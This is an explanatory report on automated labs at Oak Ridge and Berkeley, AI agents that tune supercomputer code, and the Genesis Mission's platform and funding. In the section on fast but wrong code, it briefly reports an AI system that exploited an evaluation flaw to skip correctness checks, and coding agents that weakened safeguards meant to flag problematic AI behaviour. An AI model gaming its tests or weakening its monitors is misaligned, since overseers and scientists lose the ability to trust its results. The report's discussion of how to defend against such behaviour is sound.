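Oak Ridge started the Interconnected Science Ecosystem, or INTERSECT, in 2022 to provide shared software for such experiments. Oak Ridge's *INTERSECT launches autonomous ‘labs of the future’* describes six automated laboratories for work that includes chemistry, electron microscopy, 3D printing and the power grid. *The INTERSECT Federated Architecture for the Scientific Laboratory of the Future*, also from Oak Ridge, describes an open specification the laboratory has released for connecting instruments and robots to computers.

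Electron microscopes are a good candidate for this because their operators have typically had to work at a computer beside the instrument. *Enabling Autonomous Electron Microscopy for Networked Computation and Steering* (Al-Najjar, Roccapriore and Lupini, 2022) showed that Oak Ridge's microscopes could be steered over the site's network, using separate channels for commands and data. The paper also proposed a virtual copy of the whole system so programmers could test software without taking up microscope time.

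Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Integrating Machine Learning with Microscope Control using INTERSECT* describes one experiment from start to finish. A scientist fills in a web form with settings such as the maximum number of steps. A program called the experiment controller sends the first commands to the microscope, or to a digital twin that imitates it, and passes the results to a machine learning program. That program chooses the next point to measure on the sample, and the cycle repeats. The measurements can be very large, so the system stores them on a server and sends only a short identification number to programs that don't need the full data.

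The machine learning program picks the point that it predicts will provide the most information. This suits a scientist who wants to understand the whole sample, whereas expected improvement looks for the best score. The experiment showed that the parts could work together. In its account, Oak Ridge doesn't say how many measurements the method saved or whether it found anything new about the sample.

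Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Creating the lab of the future* gives INTERSECT two goals: to speed up research and to make discoveries that would be impossible in a traditional laboratory. Ben Mintz, one of INTERSECT's directors, believes it has shown that it can speed up research, citing a chemistry system that makes products in hours instead of days by reacting chemicals as they flow through tubes. He says it has yet to prove that it can make those discoveries. Another team, which works on quantum materials, hopes to use simulations to cut the number of physical experiments by at least 80%.

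### The dispute over Berkeley's A-Lab

Work at another Department of Energy laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, showed how difficult it is to prove a discovery. Robots at its A-Lab make inorganic powders. In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory that tries to make compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. For each target compound, a model trained on published recipes generates up to five recipes based on those for similar compounds. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. The angles and heights of the peaks in the X-ray pattern depend on how the atoms are arranged, so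 software can check for the target by comparing the measured pattern with the expected one.

If the target makes up no more than half of the product, another program designs a new recipe using two chemical principles supplied by the researchers: solid ingredients tend to react two at a time, and a recipe should avoid intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the final reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, the program found a route with almost ten times as much energy available for the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%. But published recipes account for 30 of the 36 successes, by the team's current count.

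Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned whether the materials were new. In March 2024 he and others published a full reanalysis, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 products that the original paper classed as full successes, they found at least one of these problems in 35:

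| Problem | Number of products |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem is that the calculations gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In many real crystals, two metals are scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists often already know this disordered form. For example, the predicted version of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel in a regular pattern, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample lacked that peak and matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other products were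 probably known relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided more data to support the results and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. He wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

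*Nature* published a correction in 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. The title changed as well, since the original version had promised "novel materials". (These 36 are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which included two compounds made with human help and left out those that made up less than half of the product.)

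The two sides now agree on more than is apparent from their numbers. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as a success if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so a sample can count as a success even if chemists already knew the compound. They still disagree about the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues judged half of the original fits too poor to be meaningful, while the A-Lab team says that, in all 36 confirmed cases, the data fit satisfactorily only if the target is present. Outside reviewers checked the team's reanalysis. I think the A-Lab is therefore good evidence that robots can make many of their target compounds, but no evidence that they can discover new ones.

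The same mistake has happened elsewhere. Microsoft's AI model MatterGen predicted a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which researchers then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the compound was already known and had been in MatterGen's training data.

### Choosing a hypothesis and inventing one

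In both Oak Ridge's bismuth ferrite experiment and the A-Lab, the right explanation was not among those considered. Neither equation in the bismuth ferrite experiment had a peak. Leeman and colleagues say the A-Lab's analysis failed to consider whether known disordered compounds could explain its X-ray patterns. More measurements can show which of the explanations considered is best, but that explanation may still be wrong.

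Hypothesis learning chooses among models that people have written. For barium titanate, Liu and colleagues assumed that their four models covered every possibility, which was reasonable after two decades of research on how domains grow. To invent a hypothesis, a program would have to propose an explanation that nobody had given it. The bismuth ferrite program helped with this, because its uncertainty led it to measure around the unexpected peak. But people had to notice that the peak didn't fit either equation, and it was up to them to write a new one.

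Ziatdinov and colleagues suggested in 2021 how a program might take over that step. It would generate formulas at random and discard any that had inconsistent units or broke a conservation law. It would then use existing knowledge to pick the most plausible of the rest and test those by hypothesis learning. There are far too many possible formulas to test by experiment, so the method would depend heavily on how well the program narrowed them down. A formula that fit would still need a physical explanation. *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026) used a language model to help form hypotheses about domain growth in another ferroelectric film.

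## AI that writes and tunes supercomputer code, 2023 to 2026

Oak Ridge's automated instruments make a change, measure the result and choose the next change. The same loop works on computer programs, with a language model proposing edits to the code and run time as the main measurement. A trial can take minutes instead of hours, and a failed one wastes only computer time, as long as the failure is detected.

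### Why programs run far below peak speed

A supercomputer's peak speed is the number of calculations it would do per second if every processor were always busy. Frontier's is about 2.06 billion billion. The Top500 ranking is based on a test in which the computer solves one enormous set of equations, a task that suits GPUs unusually well. Frontier reaches about two-thirds of its peak in that test, but about 0.7% in HPCG, a test that resembles everyday simulations more closely.

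Most of the gap comes from moving data. By AMD's specifications, each of Frontier's graphics cards can do about 48 trillion calculations a second on 64-bit (8-byte) numbers, but it can move only about 3.2 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory. One of the most common operations in scientific computing, AXPY, multiplies each number in a list x by a constant and adds the result to the matching number in a list y. For each pair, the card does two calculations, but it also reads two numbers and writes one, which moves 24 bytes. The memory can handle about 133 billion pairs a second, which limits the card to about 267 billion calculations a second, or 0.6% of its peak.

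Processors also sit idle while they wait for each other. A simulation on a thousand GPUs usually can't start its next time step until all of them have finished the current one. If 999 GPUs take 10 milliseconds and one takes 15, perhaps because its part of the map has more storms, the 999 spend a third of every step waiting. Sending results between nodes adds delays.

Older programs often have loops that handle one grid cell at a time, while a GPU needs many thousands of cells to work on at once. Frontier's GPUs also run threads, or streams of instructions, in groups of 64 that carry out the same instruction together. If a routine treats land and ocean differently, a group with both kinds of cell must run both sets of instructions.

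A programmer might remove these delays by rearranging data in memory, dividing the grid so that each GPU has equal work, or merging loops. Suppose one loop calculates a = x + y for every cell and a second calculates b = a × c. Each loop reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one, so together they move 48 bytes per cell. If nothing else in the program needs a, a merged loop can read x, y and c and write only b, which moves 32 bytes. The arithmetic is the same, but the merged loop runs 1.5 times as fast if memory is the bottleneck.

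### How an agent optimizes a program

An AI agent can go through the same steps as a human programmer:

1. It runs the program on a typical input with a profiler, a tool that records how much time each routine takes.
2. It picks a routine that takes a large share of the time and looks for the cause, such as slow memory access.
3. The language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The agent compiles the new version. If that fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.
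5. The agent runs the new version and compares its answer with a reference, usually the output of the original program.
6. If the answer is acceptable, the agent times several runs, because other people's jobs on a shared machine can make any single timing misleading.
7. It keeps the change if the program is faster and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

The first two steps matter because speeding up one routine only helps in proportion to the time the program spends there. If a routine takes a fraction p of the run time and becomes s times faster, the whole program speeds up by:

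1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For a routine that takes 60% of the run time and becomes three times faster, this gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 1.67. A team that needed 500,000 node-hours for its simulations would need 300,000. Even if the routine took no time at all, the program would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% hasn't changed. Making a routine that takes 5% of the time a hundred times faster would speed up the program by only about 5%. The agent also has to profile again after each success, because something else may now be the better target. In the first example, the improved routine takes only a third of the new run time.

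Several groups have built similar agents. *ParaCodex* (2026) describes an agent that uses profiling to guide how it writes and translates parallel code, which does many calculations at once. In *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025), agents convert old Fortran code to Kokkos, a C++ library that lets one program run on different manufacturers' GPUs. *LASSI-EE* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite parallel scientific programs so that they use less energy.

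### Oak Ridge's tests of generated code

Oak Ridge researchers first tested whether a language model could write short parallel routines. In *Evaluation of OpenAI Codex for HPC Parallel Programming Models Kernel Generation* (2023), they asked GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant then based on OpenAI's Codex model, for six standard kernels, the small routines that do most of the arithmetic in larger programs. These included AXPY, matrix multiplication and a calculation that updates each grid cell from its neighbors. The researchers requested code in C++, Fortran, Python and Julia, with several ways of making it parallel in each language. They scored the first ten suggestions for each request, mainly on whether the code was correct and used the requested method.

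In C++, Copilot's scores depended on how widely programmers used each method. It did well with OpenMP, which is common on ordinary processors, and with CUDA, which is for NVIDIA's GPUs, but poorly with HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. That was a practical problem for Oak Ridge, since Frontier's GPUs come from AMD. Adding a keyword from the programming language to the request improved some results in Fortran and Python.

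Later in 2023, many of the same researchers compared Codex with Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Llama-2's code was wrong more often than Codex's, but better optimized when it was right. An agent with good checks can discard wrong code automatically, so the less reliable model could be the more useful one.

The work then moved from single kernels towards libraries and whole programs. In 2024 an Oak Ridge team had ChatGPT write ChatBLAS, a version of the basic vector operations that much scientific software relies on. Another project, *S3LLM* by Shaik, Wang and colleagues, addressed the problem of finding out what a large old program does before optimizing it. *S3LLM* used language models to answer questions about scientific software from its source code, metadata and documentation.

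Oak Ridge's most developed tool of this kind is ChatHPC, a system for making small, specialized programming assistants. Valero-Lara, Young and colleagues, in *ChatHPC*, list four jobs for them: making sequential code parallel, optimizing code that is already parallel, moving programs between types of hardware, and helping with programming tools. (A separate Oak Ridge project, *chatHPC*, is concerned with how long it takes to adapt and compare large models.)

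Each assistant starts from Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on computer code. The team leaves those parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. This takes only kilobytes of examples and a few minutes on two GPUs, according to ORNL's *SC'25 Artifact Repository*. The researchers then test the assistant, see where it fails, add training examples and repeat. ORNL advises that the quality of these examples matters more than the quantity.

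One assistant, ChatADIOS2, writes code for ADIOS2, a library that simulations use to store and move large amounts of data. The team compared two versions of it with the original Code Llama and with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Type of task | Code Llama | ChatADIOS2, first version | ChatADIOS2, refined | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0% | 77% | 100% | 33% |
| Defining variables | 0% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
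| Compressing data | 0% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Parallel code | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In another set of tests, the refined assistant scored 91% on making code parallel and 86% on translating it between programming methods, while GPT-4o scored 67% and 33%. The refined assistant is small enough to run on a single GPU, so a laboratory can keep sensitive code on its own machines.

The perfect scores deserve some caution. The team chose the additional training examples after seeing what the first version got wrong, so a refined assistant may do much better on those tasks than on new ones. The best check would be a set of questions that nobody looked at until training was over. It would also help to test GPT-4o with the same examples in its prompt, since they are only a few kilobytes of text and would easily fit. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the small assistants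 would do against the best models of late 2026.

The test measures whether code is correct, but correct code can still be slow. Cui, Ramesh and colleagues at George Mason University and Oak Ridge examined both correctness and speed in *Do Large Language Models Understand Performance Optimization?* (2025). They gave language models a range of typical supercomputing calculations to speed up. The models followed instructions well and could optimize some code automatically, but they often produced incorrect code and had trouble following complicated flows of data through a program. Such flows are common in large scientific applications, where a change to one routine can affect another thousands of lines away.

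In 2026, the ChatHPC group extended its approach to communication between processors with ChatMPI, which Valero-Lara presented. ChatMPI generates code for MPI, the standard way for programs on different nodes to exchange data. Mistakes in MPI code can be especially hard to find. For example, if two nodes each wait for the other's message before sending their own, the program stops.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, plans to bring its own AI agents to its El Capitan supercomputer and to Frontier. Livermore says the agents, part of a project led by the computer scientist Harshitha Menon, already write parallel code for Tuolumne, a smaller machine at the laboratory.

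### Agents that moved factoring software to GPUs

Cryptography provides the clearest recent example of what agents can do with a large existing program. RSA encryption relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. The public record for factoring one had been 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026, with AI agents involved both times.

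Both attempts used an established algorithm, the number field sieve, which looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. To factor 91, for example, it could use 10 and 3, because 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 9, and so does 3². Their difference, 10 − 3 = 7, shares a factor with 91, which is 7 × 13. For large numbers, nobody can find such a pair directly, so the algorithm first collects billions of partial results, called relations, in a stage called sieving. It then uses linear algebra to find a combination of relations that gives the two squares.

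Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored the first number, the 862-bit RSA-260. Cognition's Devin agents helped write and optimize GPU code for CADO-NFS, an existing open-source program, tune its settings, and organize the computation. According to kjfriedo's article *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* on the Czech technology site Root.cz, sieving took 3,813 GPU-days, linear algebra 467, and an initial search for a suitable polynomial 643, at an estimated total cost of $414,000. The main computation took about two weeks.

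Lu estimates that sieving took about a tenth of the computing time it would have with the best previously known methods. Sieving still took 77% of the GPU time after the improvement, so by the formula above it was the right stage to work on. If the other two stages took the same time before, the improvement would have cut the total computing time to about an eighth.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt the same program for the second number, RSA-896. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), so it used about 1,100 GPUs at a time on average. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) reports that the record was still 896 bits on 1 December and attributes the year's results to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

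It is hard to say how much of the gain came from AI. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the previous record took about 2,700 core-years on CPUs, and a GPU does far more arithmetic than one CPU core. Skilled programmers could also have moved the software to GPUs without agents, though probably more slowly. Even so, the work closely resembles what Oak Ridge needs, because the agents moved the slowest parts of a complicated CPU program to GPUs and tuned them on a large machine.

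Anyone can check the answer to a factoring problem, which is a big advantage over climate and reactor simulations, which have no such final test. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, and a computer can multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. The program can also quickly test each relation and discard any that are wrong, so a bug in the sieving code would be more likely to waste time than to produce a false result.

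### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks for the company's own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they give to agents over those months, so the increase doesn't measure improved ability alone.

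The variation between tasks is more relevant to supercomputing. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models and serve them to users. That code has to be fast as well as correct, and much of the work involves memory and GPUs, so this category is probably the closest to optimizing a scientific program.

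Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, concludes that agents have trouble with "core software engineering". That conclusion seems too broad, because the figure behind it covers only one kind of code. The figure also counts a task as a success only if the agent finishes it alone, so a task that needed one correction from a person would not count, even if the agent did most of the work.

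Whether a 25% success rate is good enough depends on how easily a laboratory can recognize failures. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but a team with a reliable automatic check can discard many failures with little effort. Without one, somebody has to read each version closely, which could take longer than writing the code.

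### Code that is fast but wrong

The most serious danger of generated code is a slightly wrong answer, because a subtle error can end up in published results, whereas a program that crashes gets fixed. *CelloAI* (2025), a paper on an AI assistant for particle physics software, warns that unchecked AI-generated code could have disastrous consequences in scientific computing.

An agent comparing the new program's output with the reference usually can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can affect the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it back to 10¹⁶. Reordered as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, it gives 1. A GPU adds numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so even a perfect translation's output will differ slightly from the original's.

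Programmers therefore set an error tolerance, such as a relative difference of at most one part in ten billion. If it is too strict, the agent will reject good code, and if it is too loose, bugs will get through. The result also depends on which values the test compares. Suppose a new routine skips one cell in a grid of a million and leaves it at zero. The grid's average changes by only about one part in a million, which could pass a loose test, but a comparison of every cell would find the error.

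Weather and turbulence make this harder, because small differences grow. If a difference of one part in 10¹⁵ doubled every simulated day, it would be as large as the weather patterns after about 50 days. Two correct versions of the program would then have storms in different places. Modelers can compare individual cells over the first few time steps, but for longer runs they have to compare statistics. They can, for example, run the old program many times from very slightly different starting points and check whether the new program's averages fall within the spread of those runs.

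Conservation laws provide a check that needs no reference. In a closed system, the total mass and energy should stay the same except for rounding. Checking these totals is a good way to catch a common bug in parallel code, where two threads update the same number at once. Say a cell contains 10 units of water, and two neighboring cells send it 2 and 3 units at the same moment. Both threads read 10, one writes 12, and the other then overwrites that with 13, so the cell ends up with 13 units instead of 15 and the total is 2 units short. Because the bug depends on timing, it may appear in only one run out of many, so a single successful test isn't enough. A conservation check would miss a routine that moved the right amount of water to the wrong cell, but a comparison with the reference should catch it.

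Reducing the precision of numbers is an especially attractive way to save time, but it can cause errors that build up over a long run. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers halves the data that a program has to move, and even smaller formats run faster on machines built for AI, such as Lux. However, 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits. Near 288 kelvin, a typical surface temperature, they are about 0.00003 degrees apart. If the physics warms a cell by 0.00001 degrees per time step, the computer rounds the new temperature back to the old one every time. After 100,000 steps, the cell should be one degree warmer, but its temperature hasn't changed. The error after one step is far too small for most tolerances to catch, so the agent's tests need to include long runs and slow changes.

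An agent can also find ways to pass the tests without doing the work. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some GPU routines 10 to 100 times faster. The company then found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. OpenAI disclosed a different case in October 2026, according to EconoTimes, in which two of its coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A laboratory can make false passes less likely by storing the reference results and test code where the agent can't change them, and by running the final tests on inputs the agent has never seen.

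## The Genesis Mission, its platform and its budget, November 2025 to November 2026

The Genesis Mission is meant to help scientists get time on the right computer and find data that other laboratories already have, which faster programs alone can't do. In its first year, it produced an early version of a shared platform and nearly 300 projects, and people argued about whether the money for them came from other research.

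### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for building an "American Science and Security Platform" and asks the president's science adviser to bring in other agencies. The main deadlines run from the day of signing:

| Deadline | What the Secretary of Energy had to do |
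|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 120 days (24 March) | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review which laboratories could run robotic experiments directed by AI |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
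| One year (24 November), then every year | Report to the president on progress |

The Department of Energy named 26 challenges, including fusion energy, the power grid and automated laboratories. It showed the platform in a pre-recorded video on 22 July 2026, a month ahead of the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that some of the audience felt slightly let down by the recording, while others were glad to see a project in progress. The order only requires the department to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, so a video may be enough.

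The order provides no money, and it makes many of its tasks "subject to available appropriations", so they depend on what Congress funds. It sets no target for scientific productivity, stating only that the programme will "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research. The aim to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" comes from a Department of Energy press release, quoted in McKenzie (2025), *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year.

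### One request through the platform

The platform has two main civilian parts. The American Science Cloud will host data and AI models and connect them to the laboratories' computers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops models and reusable software for the teams working on the challenges. Department of Energy slides from March 2026 describe the design, and the July video showed some of it.

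A university chemist on a team with a Genesis award might want to find a molecule that can separate neodymium, a metal used in magnets, from mine waste. The chemist would first sign in with a university account. Under this system, called federated identity, the university confirms who the chemist is, and the laboratories accept that confirmation instead of issuing their own accounts. Oak Ridge worked closely on federated identity. Gina Tourassi, the laboratory's head of computing, told FedScoop that single sign-on was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. Accepting another institution's logins carries the risk that somebody will steal one, so the laboratories have to agree on who is responsible.

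After the chemist signs in, a security layer checks which data and machines they may use and how much computing time their team has left.

Next, the chemist searches a catalog for measurements of how strongly different molecules bind to neodymium. Data services put the measurements into a consistent form and move them to where the chemist needs them over ESnet, the department's research network. A secure enclave, a closed-off computing area, can hold data too sensitive to share freely. The data services may be the slowest part of the platform to build. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and director of the Genesis Mission, said in November 2026 that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

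The chemist then needs a model, and the Model Access Gateway offers commercial language models without a separate purchase. The chemist picks one and generates a key, a code that lets a program send requests to the model. A general language model may be poor at predicting how a new molecule binds, so the chemist might also take a specialized model from the catalog and fine-tune it on the neodymium data.

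An AI agent can link these steps. For example, it could score 5,000 molecules with the specialized model and then send the best 50 for full simulation. The platform's tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. The chemist can also add their own tools.

The simulations could run on Frontier. Each would be packaged in a container, which holds a program and the other software it needs to run on different machines. Oak Ridge's computing facility is one of the initial "infrastructure partners" of the American Science Cloud, alongside Argonne's and Berkeley's. Oak Ridge is also one of seven laboratories in a group that represents the department's scientific user facilities, which include large instruments such as X-ray sources. Once somebody had made the best molecules, the chemist might use one of these facilities to study them.

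Oak Ridge runs some of the platform's largest computers and helped build the means of accessing the platform. Other laboratories work on other parts of it. Argonne's computing facility, for instance, is developing services for running trained models.

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the result as "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". That description is hard to reconcile with the recorded demonstration and the unfinished data. Faster sign-in also doesn't add node-hours, so if many more people can reach Frontier, they will wait longer or get less computing time unless new machines keep up with demand.

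### Awards, requests and announcements

Officials have cited very different sums for the Genesis Mission. Some of these sums overlap, and some of the largest are not money that Congress has approved for the mission.

| Date | Amount | What it is | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | Department of Energy projects, largely at national laboratories | Awarded |
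| March 2026 | About $294 million | Call for teams to work on the challenges | Teams selected |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | Request for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027 | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies | Announced |
| November 2026 | Up to $467.8 million | Senate committee's draft for Genesis work in 2027 | Not yet law |

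The $320 million included $30 million for the models consortium and $40 million for the American Science Cloud, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). The department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before the Genesis Mission existed. Part of the money came from the tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI models and scientific data and $115 million for AI at its nuclear weapons agency.

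The March 2026 call offered small teams Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and larger teams Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams had about six weeks to submit a Phase I proposal. The department received thousands of applications and announced 278 teams on 22 July, with $250 million of the money allocated. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Swayne, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which says the department could still cancel negotiations with any team "for any reason". Further selections in October brought the first-year total to 297 projects, by the department's count.

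The $5 billion is a much looser figure. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as "Federal commitments", including research awards, from agencies well beyond the Department of Energy. An agency can make such a commitment from money it already has, so the total is a poor measure of how much extra research the country will get. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that, on the day of the announcement, the White House's most senior science official said overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

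For Oak Ridge, the $1.2 billion request mattered most directly. It would have supported Lux, two AI supercomputers at Argonne (Equinox and Solstice), building upgrades and work on quantum computing. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the department planned to take the money from hydrogen energy funds that Congress had approved under President Biden. This kept the request out of the department's headline budget.

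Both chambers turned it down. The Senate committee's draft provides less than 40% as much, although it covers Genesis work in three offices and so isn't a direct replacement. Congress hasn't agreed on a budget, so the laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December 2026. Gil told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding" and couldn't reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

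### What the companies give and get

The department has tried to fill part of the gap with help from industry. It first signed agreements with 24 organizations, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. These were memorandums of understanding, which usually state what the parties intend to do without obliging them to spend anything. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. The department also set up a consortium, which grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to around 70 in November.

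Members had committed more than $800 million by the time of one Department of Energy announcement, which lists computing time and credits, access to AI models, cloud services, scientific expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts the technology companies' share alone at $2.4 billion in October. By late November, industry's total was $2.5 billion.

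These sums are hard to compare with a research budget. A company that donates computing credits with a list price of $10 million may spend much less than that to provide the computing, especially on chips that would otherwise sit idle. If prices halve the next year, the same amount of computing will be worth $5 million. A lab also can't use credits to pay a graduate student or repair a microscope. Credits are most valuable to a team that already has people, data and instruments and lacks only computing power or a good model.

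In return, members get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the programme, argues that the agreements should let publicly funded scientists use private resources and learn from industry, instead of only passing public data and expertise to companies. The executive order requires the department to write policies on who owns inventions, including those from experiments that an AI system directed, and on how companies may use federal data. A laboratory that relies on a donated model will also need a plan for when the credits run out.

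### Whether other research is paying

Worries about the budget began before the executive order. On 20 November 2025 the department announced two new offices, one for fusion and one for AI and quantum technology. Cho (2025), in *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*, reported fears that the new offices would take staff and money from the Office of Science, the largest US funder of the physical sciences. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer of the department told Cho.

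The most specific accusation concerns research grants in nuclear physics. In April, Almeida (2026) wrote in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* that these grants had fallen by 18%, to about $196 million, and that every Office of Science program expected to give up a further 10% to the Genesis Mission. Nuclear physicists calculated that this would leave no money to renew the third of ordinary grants due to expire that year. Almeida was writing for a company that sells grant-writing software, and the department has not confirmed these figures.

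A modest cut could do that much damage because more than half of the $866 million nuclear physics budget went on running accelerators and other facilities, and those costs are hard to reduce quickly. A 10 per cent cut to the budget would be about $87 million. If all of it came from grants, it would exceed the roughly $65 million needed to renew a third of them.

The same 10% looks too high for the Office of Science as a whole. A tenth of the office's $8.4 billion for 2026 would be $840 million. The December awards and the March call total about $614 million, and some of that came from the tax law and other parts of the department. Either the 10% applied to something smaller than whole program budgets, the department planned to spend more than it had announced, or the figure was wrong.

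*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes that the Office of Science is diverting research funds to the programme. The published totals support his position. The administration had asked Congress to cut the office's budget from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion in 2026 (Department of Energy, *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*), but Congress raised it. *Congress Cuts Dept. of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*, by Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports that nuclear research received the largest increase within the office, $62 million. Nuclear physicists could also apply for Genesis money, since the topics included particle accelerators and "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos". The department can reasonably say that any nuclear physics money it spends on AI for nuclear physics has stayed in the field.

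IFP writes that most Genesis funding comes from the department's regular annual budget, including money for work that the Office of Science was already supporting, or from the laboratories' own research funds. Relabeling existing AI projects takes no money from other research, but paying for new ones from the same budget means something else must shrink or grow more slowly. A physicist whose experiment has no use for AI could therefore lose a grant even in a year when nuclear physics as a whole gained $62 million.

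Some reallocation therefore seems very likely, but the scale Almeida describes remains unconfirmed. The department could largely settle the question by publishing how much each program spent on ordinary grants in 2025 and 2026 and how much each contributed to the Genesis Mission.

### Cuts to the science that AI learns from

Another criticism is that the administration wants AI to speed up science while proposing to cut much of the science. This criticism doesn't depend on whether anyone diverted money.

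For 2027 the administration requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a 13% cut. Biological and environmental research would be cut the most, by 54%. Within that, Earth and environmental modeling would lose 76%, and what remained would focus on "harnessing AI" and the Genesis Mission. The department would also close a facility that measures clouds and radiation in the atmosphere. Cuts like these could also weaken the AI, because Hu and colleagues trained their surrogate on SCREAM's output, and nobody can check the accuracy of either model without new measurements.

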